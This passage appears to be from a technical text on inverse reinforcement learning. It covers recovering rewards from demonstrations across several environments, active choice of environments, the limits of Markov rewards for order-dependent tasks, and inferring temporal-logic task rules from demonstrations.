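When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the modeller has fewer alternatives to rule out. In the city where every toll road is a bridge, the trips determined only the sum of the two weights, −2. Suppose the same drivers also visit a city with a free bridge, and cross it on 27% of trips when the alternative route is otherwise equally good. The odds of crossing are e⁻¹ to 1, so the bridge weight is −1, and the toll weight must also be −1. To fit the weights, the modeller adds up the log-likelihoods from all environments. The gradient is then the sum of the differences in feature counts, each computed with its own environment's transition probabilities.

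### Two discount factors in one environment

Changing how much the demonstrator values the future can also separate the two parts of the reward. In the original two-action environment, a demonstrator with γ = 0.5 would value one unit per step in X at 1 in total instead of 9. This demonstrator would take action a only 73% of the time if the reward came from X, but almost always, as before, if it came from the action itself.

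Rolland and colleagues prove that two demonstrators with the same reward and transition probabilities but different discount factors determine the reward up to a constant if and only if, for every non-constant function v of the state, some state has two actions that give different expected values of v at the next state. The noisy 100-cell grid meets this condition. An environment where all actions have the same outcomes does not, however many discount factors the observer sees. This is also the condition under which a single demonstrator determines a state-only reward, if such a reward exists.

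Predicting behaviour at a third discount factor can require less. Two demonstrators are enough if the environment has an action whose transition matrix commutes with all the others, meaning that the agent ends up in the same place whether it takes that action before or after any other. Moves on an unbounded grid have this property, since north then east leads to the same cell as east then north. Rolland and colleagues give a counterexample with two non-commuting actions, but commuting isn't strictly necessary, since prediction still worked on their grid, where moves at the edges don't always commute.

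In practice, changing the environment is usually easier, because a modeller rarely knows each demonstrator's exact discount factor.

### What no set of environments can show

Some parts of a reward cannot be recovered, however many environments the observer uses. Suppose the state includes the weather, which affects the roads but is beyond drivers' control. Adding 5 to the reward of every sunny state does not change any decision, because the driver gets the same amount of sunshine on every route. Rolland and colleagues prove that such a variable, called exogenous, always prevents full identification of the reward, even if it behaves differently across environments. The tile colour on the chequered floor is another example, since it alternates whatever the robot does.

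This ambiguity is harmless as long as the variable also stays outside the agent's control in the new environment. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask the narrower question of whether every reward that fits the first two demonstrators produces the right policy in a given third environment. This holds if and only if a demonstrator in the third environment would add no information about the reward, which they check with another comparison of ranks.

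They tested the idea on a grid where wind from a random direction pushes the agent one extra cell. The agent's actions don't affect the wind, so the demonstrations never fully determined the reward. But after four demonstrators, each with a different wind distribution, further demonstrators added no information, and the recovered reward gave the optimal policy under a new wind distribution.

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features can help recover it, as a model of a firm's investment decisions shows. The firm's state combines one of 20 levels of capital with one of 20 levels of exogenous productivity. Two environments that differed in how much productivity fluctuated gave a rank of 552, well below the required 799. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the corresponding test passed and they recovered all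 three weights exactly. No combination of these features is constant, so the usual ambiguity about an added constant also disappeared.

### How different is different enough

The rank test assumes that the observer knows the policies exactly. A finite number of demonstrations from two environments that pass the test can still provide almost no information about the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this with two states, here called red and green, and two actions, hold and go. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step in green and 0 in red, with γ = 0.9 and τ = 1.

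In the first environment, the next state is red with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does, so its choices contain no information about the reward. In the second, the probability of red is 0.25, plus β if the agent holds in red. Any β above zero passes the rank test. If an algorithm returned the true reward with its sign reversed, green would give a reward of −1 per step. The table shows how often a soft-optimal agent in red would choose go under the true and reversed rewards, and how many choices are needed to separate the two probabilities by two standard errors.

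| β | Go, true reward | Go, reversed reward | Choices needed | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 35% | about 12 | 22° |
| 0.1 | 52.4% | 47.6% | about 450 | 3.8° |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 49.8% | about 50,000 | 0.4° |

With β = 0.01 and a few thousand choices, an algorithm could easily return the reversed reward. The mistake becomes costly in a third environment, where green is permanent, go leads there from red, and hold stays in red. A soft-optimal agent with the true reward chooses go on 79% of steps in red, but one with the reversed reward does so on only 4%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculate a loss of 4.81. (Their printed formula for this environment has red and green the wrong way round, but the loss matches the version described here.)

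The last column of the table gives the second principal angle between the spaces of shaping terms that the two environments hide. The first is always zero, because both spaces contain the constants. The second measures how close the spaces come to sharing another direction, and it is zero exactly when the rank test fails. If the demonstrators fall short of optimal by at most ε under the recovered reward, the loss under any transition probabilities is at most

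ε / (ησ sin²(angle/2)),

where η and σ are constants that depend on the entropy term and the problem. Reducing β from 0.5 to 0.01 makes the factor 1/sin² more than 3,000 times larger, which is close to the increase in the number of choices needed.

The bound is better for comparing pairs of environments than for certifying a reward. For ordinary entropy, its constants include a factor of exp(2|R|max / (τ(1 − γ))), which is about 500 million when the largest reward and the temperature are 1 and γ = 0.9. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that these are worst-case values, but their experiment supports the bound's ranking of environment pairs. Two demonstrators crossed a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. Stronger winds made the angle larger, and the recovered reward transferred better both to a south wind and to a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a new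 direction.

Errors in the transition probabilities can also distort the rank test, because even tiny errors can raise a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues guard against this by checking the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to losing another rank. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and each estimated transition matrix within 0.01 of the true one, this value must exceed about 0.025 for the test to be reliable.

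Economists face the same problem when they infer what firms earn from entering a market. A rival's behaviour is part of a firm's environment, and Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, ask how much it must vary. Rivals that enter with probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can satisfy a rank test for identification, but the payoffs may still be estimated very imprecisely. With a tenth of the variation, about 100 times as much data is needed, or about 10,000 times if the payoff depends on two rivals jointly. Changing the transition probabilities doesn't compensate for a rival whose behaviour hardly varies. In their data on US airlines, Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observations. Even the best-measured effect of a rival that passed the rank test had an interval of 52.7 units, compared with a range of 8.9 in the observed behaviour.

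### Choosing environments for the demonstrator

If the learner can choose where the demonstrator acts, it can look for environments that differ in useful ways. Moving an obstacle or changing a simulator's settings often costs less than another demonstration. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment where the current knowledge of the reward would lead to the worst performance:

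1. Draw a sample of rewards that are plausible given the demonstrations so far.
2. For each candidate environment, find the policy with the smallest average loss across these rewards.
3. Choose the environment where that smallest average loss is largest, and ask for a demonstration there.

An environment scores highly only if the plausible rewards lead to different behavior in it and acting on the wrong one would lose a lot of reward. In a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, a demonstrator who always starts from the same place visits only the nearest goal, so repeating the same maze never reveals the other two. By choosing where to place obstacles, the method located all three goals and the lava strips in three rounds, with two demonstrations per round. Demonstrations in three random mazes did not reveal all the goals.

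For larger tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted adversarial IRL so that all environments share one reward network but each has its own shaping network. For each task, they then trained new policies on the learned rewards in ten unseen environments, which differed in walls, gravity or the agent's body. Every method received 50 demonstrations. In the table, 100 is the demonstrator's performance and 0 is a random policy's.

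| Method | Maze | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Adversarial IRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Adversarial IRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Learning from chosen environments beat learning from a single environment on all four tasks. The evidence that choosing environments beats selecting them at random is weaker, because the difference is never more than about one and a half standard errors and favours random selection on two tasks. A copied policy sometimes transfers better than any learned reward, as it did on the swimmer.

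*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher who already knows the reward. The teacher first picks environments that each rule out rewards the others allow, then picks informative feedback within them. On environments held back for testing, this led to much lower losses than spreading the same amount of feedback evenly. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward most when there were only five pieces of feedback, while comparisons between pairs of paths narrowed it down most when feedback was unlimited. However, a person who demonstrates a task because its reward is hard to write down can't act as this teacher.

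### Querying where the most remains to be learned

Villin and colleagues choose environments by how much information they would add, and prove how fast the resulting reward improves. They measure information by the curvature of the log-likelihood. The total curvature across all environments queried so far shows how well the demonstrations determine each combination of weights. For each combination, they divide the curvature that one more query in a candidate environment would add by the curvature already accumulated. The environment's information gain is the largest of these ratios.

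Suppose there are ten cities. In nine of them, every bridge charges a toll and every toll road is a bridge, so trips reveal only the sum of the two weights. The tenth has a free bridge, and its trips reveal the bridge weight. Assume that each trip gives the same amount of information about the quantity it reveals. After one trip in each city, the learner has nine trips' worth of information about the sum and one trip's worth about the bridge weight. The information gain from another trip is 1/9 in each of the nine cities and 1 in the tenth, so the learner queries the tenth next. Once the two kinds of information balance, it alternates between the tenth city and the other nine. After 100 trips, about 50 will have been in the tenth city. If the learner had visited the cities in turn, only ten would have been there, and the squared error in the bridge weight would have been about five times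 as large.

The curvature depends on the true weights, which the learner has to estimate. The algorithm therefore has two phases:

1. **Warm-up.** Query the available environments in turn until the weights are accurate enough to estimate the curvatures.
2. **Active phase.** After each demonstration, refit the weights to all the data, recompute the information gains, and query the environment with the largest one.

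An environment with a large information gain is also one where the current reward may perform badly, because it depends on weights the learner knows poorly. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in each available environment is at most its information gain times a factor that reflects the noise in the demonstrations. Querying the largest gain therefore reduces the worst of these bounds. After n rounds with one demonstration each, the loss in every available environment is at most proportional to

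d × D / n,

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of independent combinations of weights that the environments can reveal between them, and D is a similar number that grows when random transitions add noise to the feature counts. The guarantee requires the warm-up to take no more than half the rounds. Apart from the length of the warm-up, it doesn't depend on the number of environments. For a learner that keeps taking environments in turn, the analysis gives a bound with the number of environments in place of d, which would be 10 instead of 2 for the ten cities.

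For an environment outside the available set, the bound has a second term that more data cannot reduce. This term covers combinations of weights that matter in the new environment but cannot be identified from any of the available ones. If every toll road in all ten cities were a bridge, selecting better among the cities could not prevent mistakes on a toll road without a bridge.

These results assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and is the same in every environment. They also assume that the demonstrator is soft-optimal with a known temperature, though a slightly wrong temperature adds only a small loss. The learner must know the transition probabilities or have an accurate simulator.

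### How many demonstrations active selection saves

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner could query ten environments and saw 100 demonstrations. When all ten hid the same parts of the reward, all methods did about equally well. The next table shows two other cases, one where the environments differed from each other to a similar degree and one where some were nearly redundant and others unusual. The figures are the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

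| Method | Similar degree of difference | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active selection after warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Environment design | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Robust imitation from several environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Reward learned from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
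| GAIL, one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

Using several environments made the largest difference in the first column. The learner's method of choosing environments mattered mainly in the second column, where taking them in turn wasted queries on redundant ones. In both columns, a reward learned from a single environment transferred worse than a policy copied from a single environment.

The largest saving came in a set of 100 small mazes with three goals of unknown value. Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that the learner taking mazes in turn reached with 100, hence the paper's claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations. The two-phase version caught up only after about 60. In the random environments with uneven differences, spending a third of the budget on the warm-up raised the final loss by about 15%. The theorem therefore does not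 cover the version with the largest saving. Villin and colleagues suggest that active selection may not need a warm-up because it naturally begins with environments that reveal something new.

The active learner often chose mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal. Such mazes can be informative, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had regarded them as uninformative. If the maze is open, a soft-optimal demonstrator moves at random, which shows that the reachable cells all have the same reward. This inference depends on the demonstrator behaving exactly as the model assumes, as the simulated ones did. A person who realised that the goals were out of reach might stop, and the learner could mistake this for a preference for the cell where they stopped.

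Environment design is also slower because, in round k, it must solve about k planning problems for each available environment to choose the next one. Active selection reuses policies already computed when fitting the reward. But Kleine Buening and colleagues applied environment design to simulated robots with continuous movements, while Villin and colleagues tested active selection only on environments small enough for exact planning and left neural-network rewards to future work.

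## What feature counts lose about the order of events

Demonstrations from several environments can fill gaps in a reward only if the reward is a sum over single steps. In many everyday tasks, the value of an event depends on what came before it. A cook has to stir before serving, and a robot has to pick up a key before going to a locked door. Adding up features along a path discards the order of events.

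### Equal averages give equal weights

The likelihood depends on the demonstrations only through their average feature counts, so two sets with the same averages give the same weights, whatever order the events came in. This holds for causal-entropy IRL too.

On the commute, suppose one driver always takes the motorway and then the streets, while another always takes the streets and then the motorway. Both average three motorway miles and three street miles. For either driver, MaxEnt IRL fits a model that uses all four routes equally often, because that mixture matches these averages and has the highest possible entropy. The model therefore gives a probability of only 25% to the route that the driver always takes.

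Counting miles before and after the river separately would distinguish these two drivers, but even the most detailed counts can miss a habit that depends on the past. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that every policy with finite visit counts has a memoryless counterpart that takes each action in each state as often, on average, as the original does. They illustrate this with an agent that repeats one action a fixed number of times and then stops.

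For example, a robot cook might have to stir a pot exactly three times and then serve, while the state records only that it is at the stove. The memoryless counterpart stirs with probability 3/4 and serves with probability 1/4. Like the original policy, it averages three stirs and one serving, so the two have the same expected reward under every reward that is a sum of per-step rewards. But it serves without stirring in 25% of runs and stirs exactly three times in only 11% (0.75³ × 0.25). MaxEnt IRL learns this same policy from perfect demonstrations, with a weight of ln 0.75 ≈ −0.29 per stir. Abbeel and Ng's matching guarantee does not apply to this task, because it covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features.

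### A key and a door

Suppose a robot starts in a corridor with a key two steps to its left and a locked door four steps to its right. It must fetch the key and then go to the door. The features count steps, visits to the key and visits to the door. To simplify the arithmetic, we restrict the model to two routes, much as Ziebart and colleagues trained their taxi model on a fixed set of reasonable routes. Going to the key first takes 2 + 6 = 8 steps, and going to the door first takes 4 + 6 = 10.

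Both routes visit the key once and the door once, so the weights on the key and the door add the same amount to each route and cancel. Only the step weight matters. If it is −1, then

P(key first) / P(door first) = exp(−8 + 10) = e² ≈ 7.4,

and the model gives key-first a probability of 88%.

In a new layout, the key is four steps to the left and the door is two steps to the right. Going to the key first now takes ten steps and going to the door first takes eight, so the same weight gives the door-first route a probability of 88%. The recovered reward never included the order of events. A penalty on steps was enough to produce the correct route in training because that route happened to be the shorter one.

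A more consistent demonstrator makes the transfer worse. With a weight of −2 per step, the model assigns 98% probability to key-first paths in training and 98% to door-first paths in the new layout.

Collecting demonstrations in both layouts doesn't solve the problem. A demonstrator who always fetches the key first averages nine steps across the two layouts. The model matches that average only if the step weight is zero, and it then gives each order a probability of 50% in both layouts. The modeller can at least tell from the poor fit that the reward lacks something, which they couldn't tell from first-layout data alone.

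### Discounts and timetables

Discounting makes the counts depend on when events happen. With γ = 0.9, reaching the key at step 2 counts as 0.81 and reaching it at step 10 counts as 0.35, so the two routes no longer have the same counts. Suppose the key has a weight of 10, the door has a weight of 2, and steps have no weight. The table compares this reward with the undiscounted reward that gives each step a weight of −1.

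| Distance from start | Key-first, −1 per step | Key-first, discounted visits |
|---|---|---|
| Key 2, door 4 (training) | 88% | 98% |
| Key 4, door 2 | 12% | 79% |
| Key 12, door 2 | under 0.01% | 37% |

The discounted reward still works after the first change of layout but fails after the second. It values the key more than the door, and values both more the sooner the robot reaches them. But it also rewards reaching the door without the key, so going to the door first yields a higher return once the key is far enough away.

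Another option is to index the features by time, with one weight for being at the key at step 2 and another for being at the door at step 8. When the key is four steps away, the robot cannot fetch it and reach the door before step 10. But it can still collect the step-8 reward by walking straight to the door without the key and waiting there.

Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, found similar failures in robots that learn from one video. The methods they criticise reward a robot for producing camera frames that resemble those in the video:

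- **Optimal transport** pairs the robot's frames with the video's without regard to order. In one example, it gives the same reward for visiting the subgoals in reverse.
- **Dynamic time warping** keeps the pairs in order but lets many robot frames share one video frame. A robot can earn a high reward by staying at an intermediate subgoal until the last few frames.
- **TemporalOT** pairs frames only if they occur at about the same time, so it works well when the robot and the video keep the same pace.

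Huey and colleagues' alternative, ORCA, tracks how much of the video the robot has covered in order. Let P(t, j) be the estimated probability that the robot's frame at time t matches video frame j. The coverage of the first j frames by time t is the larger of two numbers: their coverage one step earlier, and P(t, j) times the current coverage of the first j − 1 frames. The first number lets the robot keep its progress however long it takes, and the second counts a match with frame j only to the extent that the robot has already covered the earlier frames. The reward at each step is the coverage of all frames but the last, multiplied by the probability that the robot is now at the last one.

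The experiment covered ten simulated manipulation tasks, using videos that ran at normal speed for the first fifth and five to ten times faster after that. TemporalOT averaged 11% of the expert's return, and ORCA averaged 50%. A crude baseline that counts completed subgoals using a distance threshold also beat TemporalOT, averaging 16%. TemporalOT and ORCA used the same image features and distance measure, so the gap between them probably comes from how they treat timing. ORCA still scored close to zero on three of the ten tasks. It is also not a form of MaxEnt IRL, so the experiment supports the general point about timetables but does not measure how often MaxEnt IRL fails.

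### More flexible rewards

Deep MaxEnt IRL scores each state with a neural network, which can combine features in ways a weighted sum cannot, but it still adds up the scores of individual states. In the corridor, let g be any function of whether a cell contains the key, the door or nothing. In training, the key-first route enters an empty cell six times and the door-first route eight times, so the key-first reward minus the door-first reward is −2g(empty). In the new layout the counts are swapped, and the difference is +2g(empty). Any network that gives the key-first route a higher reward in training will therefore give the door-first route a higher reward in the new layout, by the same margin.

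If the network also received each cell's position, it could give key-first routes a higher total reward in training by assigning more reward to some stretches of the corridor than to others. That reward would still depend on where the robot is, not on whether it holds the key.

Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022), in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested MaxEnt IRL on tasks in a simulated office. It learned to reach one location while avoiding obstacles, but failed on all four tasks that depended on order, such as fetching coffee before going to the office, or visiting points A, B, C and D in turn. It learned all four when the state included a memory of the agent's progress, which another algorithm had inferred from the demonstrations.

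In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm had to touch coloured balls in various orders. The baseline, f-IRL, which matches how often the arm visits each state, levelled off at the partial reward for reaching the final ball. Adding memory solved three of the four tasks but did worse than the baseline on the most complex one, perhaps because the algorithm inferred the wrong memory. Both experiments hid the agent's progress from the baselines, so the theory predicts their failure on ordered tasks.

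### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of paths. Under the first and simplest definition, a reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one. They proved that, under each definition, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

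One of their counterexamples requires an agent to choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. On the commute, this would be a driver who wants exactly one motorway leg and doesn't mind which. Let m₁ and s₁ be the rewards for taking the motorway or the streets on the first leg, and m₂ and s₂ those on the second. Then

(m₁ + s₂) + (s₁ + m₂) = (m₁ + m₂) + (s₁ + s₂).

The two acceptable routes always have the same combined reward as the two unacceptable ones, so they cannot both have a higher reward than both unacceptable routes. Another example is a robot on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it never changes direction.

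Neither task requires memory to carry out. A robot that always goes north, for instance, doesn't need to remember anything. But whether one choice is acceptable depends on the choice made elsewhere, and a sum of separate rewards cannot represent that dependence.

Abel and colleagues also sampled random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, Markov rewards could not express some of the tasks, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside specially constructed examples, though random tasks may not resemble the ones people care about. For a known finite environment, an efficient algorithm can check whether a suitable reward exists and return one if it does.

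Their most relevant theorem for transfer is that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments with the same states and actions, even though no single reward works in all of them. The corridor has a similar problem if every empty cell must have the same reward. To favour key-first, that reward has to be negative in the first layout and positive in the second.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a later theorem by Bowling and colleagues that gives an exact condition. A Markov reward can represent preferences over policies if and only if the preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory and a fifth axiom about time. With a fixed discount factor, the five axioms together imply that

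value of an event followed by a future = reward of the event + γ × value of that future.

Then reaching the door next adds the same value whether the robot has just picked up the key or just walked through an empty cell. The key–door task violates this condition because the door is worth reaching only after the robot has picked up the key.

Tasks can also be hard to express with Markov rewards for reasons other than order. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which these rewards can express tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

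### What the state has to remember

These limits depend on how the state is described. If the corridor robot's state also records whether it holds the key, reaching the door with the key and reaching it without the key are separate events that can have different weights. Suppose each step has a weight of −1 and reaching the door without the key has a weight of −6. The log-odds of key-first are then 2 + 6 = 8 in the first layout and −2 + 6 = 4 in the second, so the model's probability of key-first is above 98% in both.

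The first layout alone determines only the total of 8, which could come entirely from a dislike of walking. Demonstrations from both layouts can separate the two weights, but only with the added memory. However, the reward still weighs order against distance. If the key is 12 steps away and the door is two, going to the key first is ten steps longer, and the model gives a 98% probability to going to the door first.

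*HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) adds this kind of memory to robot tasks with a sequence of k subgoals. The paper points out that rewarding the end of each subtask does not enforce the order, so it adds k yes-or-no entries to the state to record which subgoals the robot has reached. It then applies ordinary MaxEnt IRL to the enlarged state. With a linear reward, this adds only k weights, whereas the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task.

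One test was a parallel-parking simulation in which a car pulls up and then backs in. Learning with the memory-based reward reached an 80% success rate in 32% fewer time steps than learning with a reward from ordinary MaxEnt IRL. When the car could observe its position and orientation but not its velocity, it sometimes had to act differently at similar points in the two stages, and only the memory-based reward led to 80% success.

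In the lava-grid task of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, the rule that a wet robot must dry off before it recharges needs two bits of memory. The first bit records whether the robot is wet. Water sets it and a drying tile clears it. The second bit records whether the robot has ever recharged while wet, and nothing clears it.

| Order of tiles | Wet at the end | Recharged while wet | Task done |
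|---|---|---|---|
| Water, drying tile, charger | No | No | Yes |
| Drying tile, water, charger | Yes | Yes | No |
| Water, charger, drying tile, charger | No | Yes | No |

The first two paths have identical tile counts. The third ends with the robot dry and on a charger, so only the second bit shows that it broke the rule. A reward could penalise each recharge while wet using the first bit alone, but judging whether the whole path followed the rule requires both bits.

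A separate weight for wetness, like the one in Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' MaxEnt IRL experiment, does not express the rule that the robot must dry off before recharging. The weight applies on every wet step, wherever the robot is, so if recharging ends the run, a penalty for being wet gives a wet robot an incentive to go straight to the charger. The reward needs a weight for being wet and on a charger at the same time. Learning one reward for recharging safely and another for drying off, then adding them, is also unreliable. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues warn that the resulting behaviour can vary wildly with the rewards' relative scale and the discount factor.

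A reward machine is a general way to add such memory. It has a finite set of memory states, rules specifying which events move it from one state to another, and a reward for each move. For the corridor, three states are enough: no key, key in hand, and door reached with the key. *RM-VLM* (2026) explains that the memory states summarise the task's history, so a reward that depends on the past becomes a Markov reward over pairs of environment state and memory state.

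A designer who already knows the task can choose this memory in advance. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out that this is impossible in inverse reinforcement learning, because the reward determines which parts of the history matter and is not yet known. Storing the entire history would avoid the choice, but a robot with four moves has about a trillion possible action sequences after 20 steps. If each history had its own weight, a demonstration of one would also provide no information about the value of any other.

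## Inferring tasks that depend on history

A learner that cannot store the whole history has to guess which parts of it matter, and simple guesses often fail. For the wet-robot task, a modeller might add one bit of memory per tile colour to record whether the robot has ever touched a tile of that colour. A robot that touches water, then a drying tile, then a charger ends up with the same bits set as one that touches the drying tile before the water and recharges wet. A bit that water sets and drying clears would distinguish the two, but the modeller would need to know the task already to choose it.

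Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoid this problem by inferring the task first. They restrict the reward to a task specification, a rule that every complete path either satisfies or breaks. The learner compares candidate rules, and each rule determines what the robot has to remember.

### Scoring a rule against random behaviour

A rule can serve as the only feature in maximum-entropy IRL, with f(path) = 1 if the path satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not. Let p be the share of demonstrations that satisfy the rule, and let q be the probability that a robot acting at random would satisfy it. The derivation then becomes very short:

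1. The path formula multiplies each path's probability under random actions by exp(θ · f(path))/Z. All satisfying paths therefore get the same factor, and all other paths share a different one.
2. The satisfying paths have a total probability of q under random actions and must have a total of p in the model, so their factor is p/q. The factor for the other paths is (1 − p)/(1 − q).
3. For n demonstrations, the likelihood relative to random behaviour is

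score = (p/q)ⁿᵖ × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))ⁿ⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾.

A rule scores highly if the demonstrations satisfy it much more often than random actions do. Suppose five demonstrations all satisfy two rules, which random behaviour satisfies 10% and 50% of the time. The stricter rule scores 10⁵ = 100,000 and the looser one 2⁵ = 32, so the stricter rule is favoured by 3,125 to 1. The looser rule scores lower because a robot acting at random would satisfy it five times in a row in one out of 32 attempts.

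A rule can still score well when some demonstrations break it. If one of the five demonstrations broke the stricter rule, that rule would still score about 910, or 28 times as much as the looser one. The score also stays finite when every demonstration follows the rule, even though the weight θ becomes infinite, as it did for the driver who never turned left.

Two safeguards are necessary. A rule and its opposite always have the same score, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues exclude any rule that the demonstrations satisfy less often than random actions would. Choosing rules by score can also lead to overfitting. With five demonstrations, the rule "follow one of these five paths exactly" would score higher than any broader rule they all satisfy, so the modeller has to exclude it from the candidates or give it a low prior probability.

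### Recovering the drying rule

In the experiment, the robot already had a rule to reach a charger and avoid lava. A person gave five demonstrations to teach it to dry off before recharging. A small grammar generated 930 candidate rules, including the unhelpful one that the robot should be wet before entering lava. The grammar combined four tile colours with temporal operators such as "at every step so far", "at least once" and "since".

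The slow step is computing q, which took about 0.4 seconds per rule on average. The algorithm skips most of these computations by using implications between rules. If rule A implies rule B, random actions satisfy A no more often than B. If the same demonstrations satisfy both rules, A scores at least as high as B, so the algorithm doesn't need to compute q for B. The algorithm worked from stricter rules to looser ones, computed q for 172 of the 930 candidates, and finished in about 95 seconds.

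The selected rule was exactly the intended one. Whenever the robot is on a charger, if it has ever touched water, it must have touched a drying tile since it last touched water. The robot can combine this rule with the lava rule by requiring both, so nobody has to choose relative weights for two rewards.

The method depends on a short list of candidates. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used a logic solver to work out which rules imply which others. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) consider every possible memory of a given size, which gives millions of candidates even for small tasks. They estimate that comparing every pair of candidates, trillions in all, would take weeks or months.

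### Random outcomes and decision diagrams

Because the score comes from the path formula, it treats random outcomes too optimistically. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia replaced it with a causal-entropy version in 2019. They compared the two on a single failed demonstration, in which wind disrupted a robot's attempt to reach a charger without touching lava. The causal version made the intended task more than three times as likely as avoiding lava alone, recharging alone, or random behaviour. The older version ranked the intended task last of the four.

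The soft Bellman equations require a state that contains everything the rule depends on, which could be the whole history. For a yes-or-no rule, however, most histories are interchangeable. Two histories that leave the robot in the same cell, equally wet and with the same time left, have the same possible futures. Once the robot has touched lava, its later choices cannot change the result.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia therefore merge identical futures and skip choices that cannot affect the outcome. The result is a binary decision diagram, a compact flow chart whose size grows at most linearly with the number of steps. The planner has to correct for the skipped choices, because each choice among k actions adds ln k to the soft value even when it doesn't affect the outcome.

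The test used an 8-by-8 grid where each move had a 1-in-32 chance of slipping to the left. The robot had ten steps to complete the wet-robot task. One of the six demonstrations failed because the robot kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off. The diagram for the full task had only 577 nodes and took 1.6 seconds to build.

| Candidate rule | Log-likelihood relative to random behaviour |
|---|---|
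| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Do not recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava, and do not recharge while wet | −2 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three requirements | 27 |

Even with the failed demonstration, the full task leads the next-best rule by 12, or odds of about 160,000 to 1. But the comparison covered only these seven rules and random behaviour. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia left open how to find good candidates and how to set their prior probabilities.

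### Searching over automata

A 2021 method, Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS), looks for candidates without a fixed list. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues represent each task as a finite automaton, which resembles a reward machine but only accepts or rejects a path. There are infinitely many automata, so DISS uses the demonstrations to guide the search. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw a small automaton that agrees with a list of paths labelled as successes or failures. The list is empty at first.
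2. Compute the soft-optimal policy for this automaton and find the points where the demonstrator's choices have the most effect on how improbable the demonstrations are.
3. Choose a path that branches off at such a point, reverse its label so that the demonstrations become more probable, and add it to the list.

Suppose a robot slips into water, detours to a drying tile and then heads for a charger. If the rule were only to avoid lava and recharge, the detour would be surprising, since walking straight to the charger would also succeed. DISS therefore labels the direct path a failure. The next automaton has to reject that path, and one of the simplest ways to do so is to require drying off. DISS chooses the final automaton by balancing its size against how improbable the demonstrations are under it.

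When DISS already had the rules about lava and chargers, it found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds from one unfinished demonstration. Without those rules, it used two complete demonstrations and learned both the drying requirement and that touching lava means permanent failure. In both tests, it found more probable automata in fewer rounds than a method that listed automata from smallest to largest.

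The learned automata still differed from the true one, mainly in cases that the grid made almost impossible to distinguish. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that the learner cannot infer that it should avoid lava if the demonstrator's environment has none.

The search also relied on simplified paths, which left out blank tiles and treated a run of the same colour as a single visit. This favours automata that do not count, which suits the drying task but would hide the difference between stirring a pot once and stirring it three times.

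### Rules written by the user

Alternatively, a person can write the rules, and the demonstrations can be used to fill in the rest. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) uses a logic that also grades how well a path satisfies a rule. If the rule is to stay at least one cell away from obstacles, the grade is the path's smallest distance to an obstacle minus one. A path whose closest approach to an obstacle is three cells gets a grade of 2, and one that hits an obstacle gets −1.

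The method ranks demonstrations by a weighted sum of these grades. It rewards the states along good demonstrations and penalises the states where bad ones break a safety rule, so it can learn from failures as well as successes. It used three demonstrations on a 5-by-5 grid, compared with 70 for causal-entropy IRL, and five on an 8-by-8 grid with holes in the ice, compared with 800.

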